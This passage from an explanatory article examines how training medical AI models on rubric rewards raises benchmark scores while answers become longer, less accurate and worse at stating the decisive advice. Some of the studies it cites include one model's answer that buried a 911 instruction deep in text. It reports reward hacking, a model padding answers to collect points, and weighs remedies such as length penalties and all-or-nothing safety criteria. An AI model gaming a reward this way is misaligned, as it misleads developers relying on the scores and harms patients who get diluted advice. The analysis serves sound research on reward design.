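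A better training judge kept this share between 15 and 21%, but it didn't solve the problem. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

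Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the rubrics caused the decline. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way the answer might mislead. The size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model per setting and used models as judges. Physicians might see a smaller or larger decline.

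*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar decline and attributes much of it to adding up points. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured both its ordinary HealthBench score and its "appropriateness", which is its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long as before. In one, the instruction to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

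Before training, the researchers edited 300 answers to see what the reward would encourage. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it.

They then changed how the program combined the criteria.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
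|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of points, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum of points, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a clause for serious failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In an all-or-nothing group, an answer earns points only if it meets every criterion, so meeting easy criteria can't make up for missing a hard one in the same group. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing does harm. But even the best method stayed 17 points below the untrained model, so the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues may also be right. The two explanations are compatible, because a sum rewards each added item and few criteria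 penalize additions.

The untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what the rubrics required. When the researchers trained the model to copy answers supplied with the same data, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score also rose.

### Penalties for length

Some developers now subtract points for long answers. HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' questions, sets a reference length of 2,000 characters and deducts about 2.9 percentage points for every 1,000 beyond it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a higher rate of about 7.8 percentage points to the difficult questions in the original HealthBench. At that rate, the 7 points for mentioning fluids in the haemophilia example would offset the deduction for about 3,600 extra characters.

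Developers can also adapt to this rule. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that was instructed to cut filler but keep items such as drug doses and warning signs, which earn points. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Clinicians may well prefer such answers, but in the experiment above, shortening answers did almost nothing to restore appropriateness. A length penalty alone is therefore unlikely to stop a model from leaving out the decision that matters most.

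### Errors that cancel all other points

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes larger penalties for faults, instructing the judge to deduct at least as many points for each one as the answer could gain by adding content. This resembles raising the penalty for death until no realistic number of cures can offset it. The judge must estimate the possible gain for every question.

*HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training AI systems, goes further by giving a system zero reward for the whole task if it fails one safety-critical criterion. The tested models often met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored zero. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the same rule for its open-ended questions. Under this rule, the haemophilia answer without a call for help would score zero whatever its other merits.

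Giving zero for every serious error can slow learning, because a nearly perfect attempt gets no more reward than a useless one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a related problem with merging all criteria into one all-or-nothing item. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so there was no basis for making some answers in the group more likely than others.

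The rule also magnifies grading errors. If an answer has to pass five safety checks and the judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe answer on each one, about 23% of safe answers will score zero. Physicians often disagree about emergency referrals, which suggests that such errors could be hard even to identify.

The rule also does not give safety absolute priority during training. It prevents other merits from offsetting an error within the same answer, but training maximises the average score over many answers. Suppose one way of answering is always safe and scores 50%, while another scores 90% except for one time in ten, when it contains a fatal error and scores zero. The second averages 81%, so training favours it, and would continue to do so until the risk of a fatal error reached about 44%. A score of zero is a finite penalty, and its size depends on how many points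 the safe answers earn.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports dangerous errors separately from the total score. A hospital choosing between two models could then see whether the higher-scoring model makes more dangerous errors. To train a model with a scalar reward, a developer would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a dangerous error.
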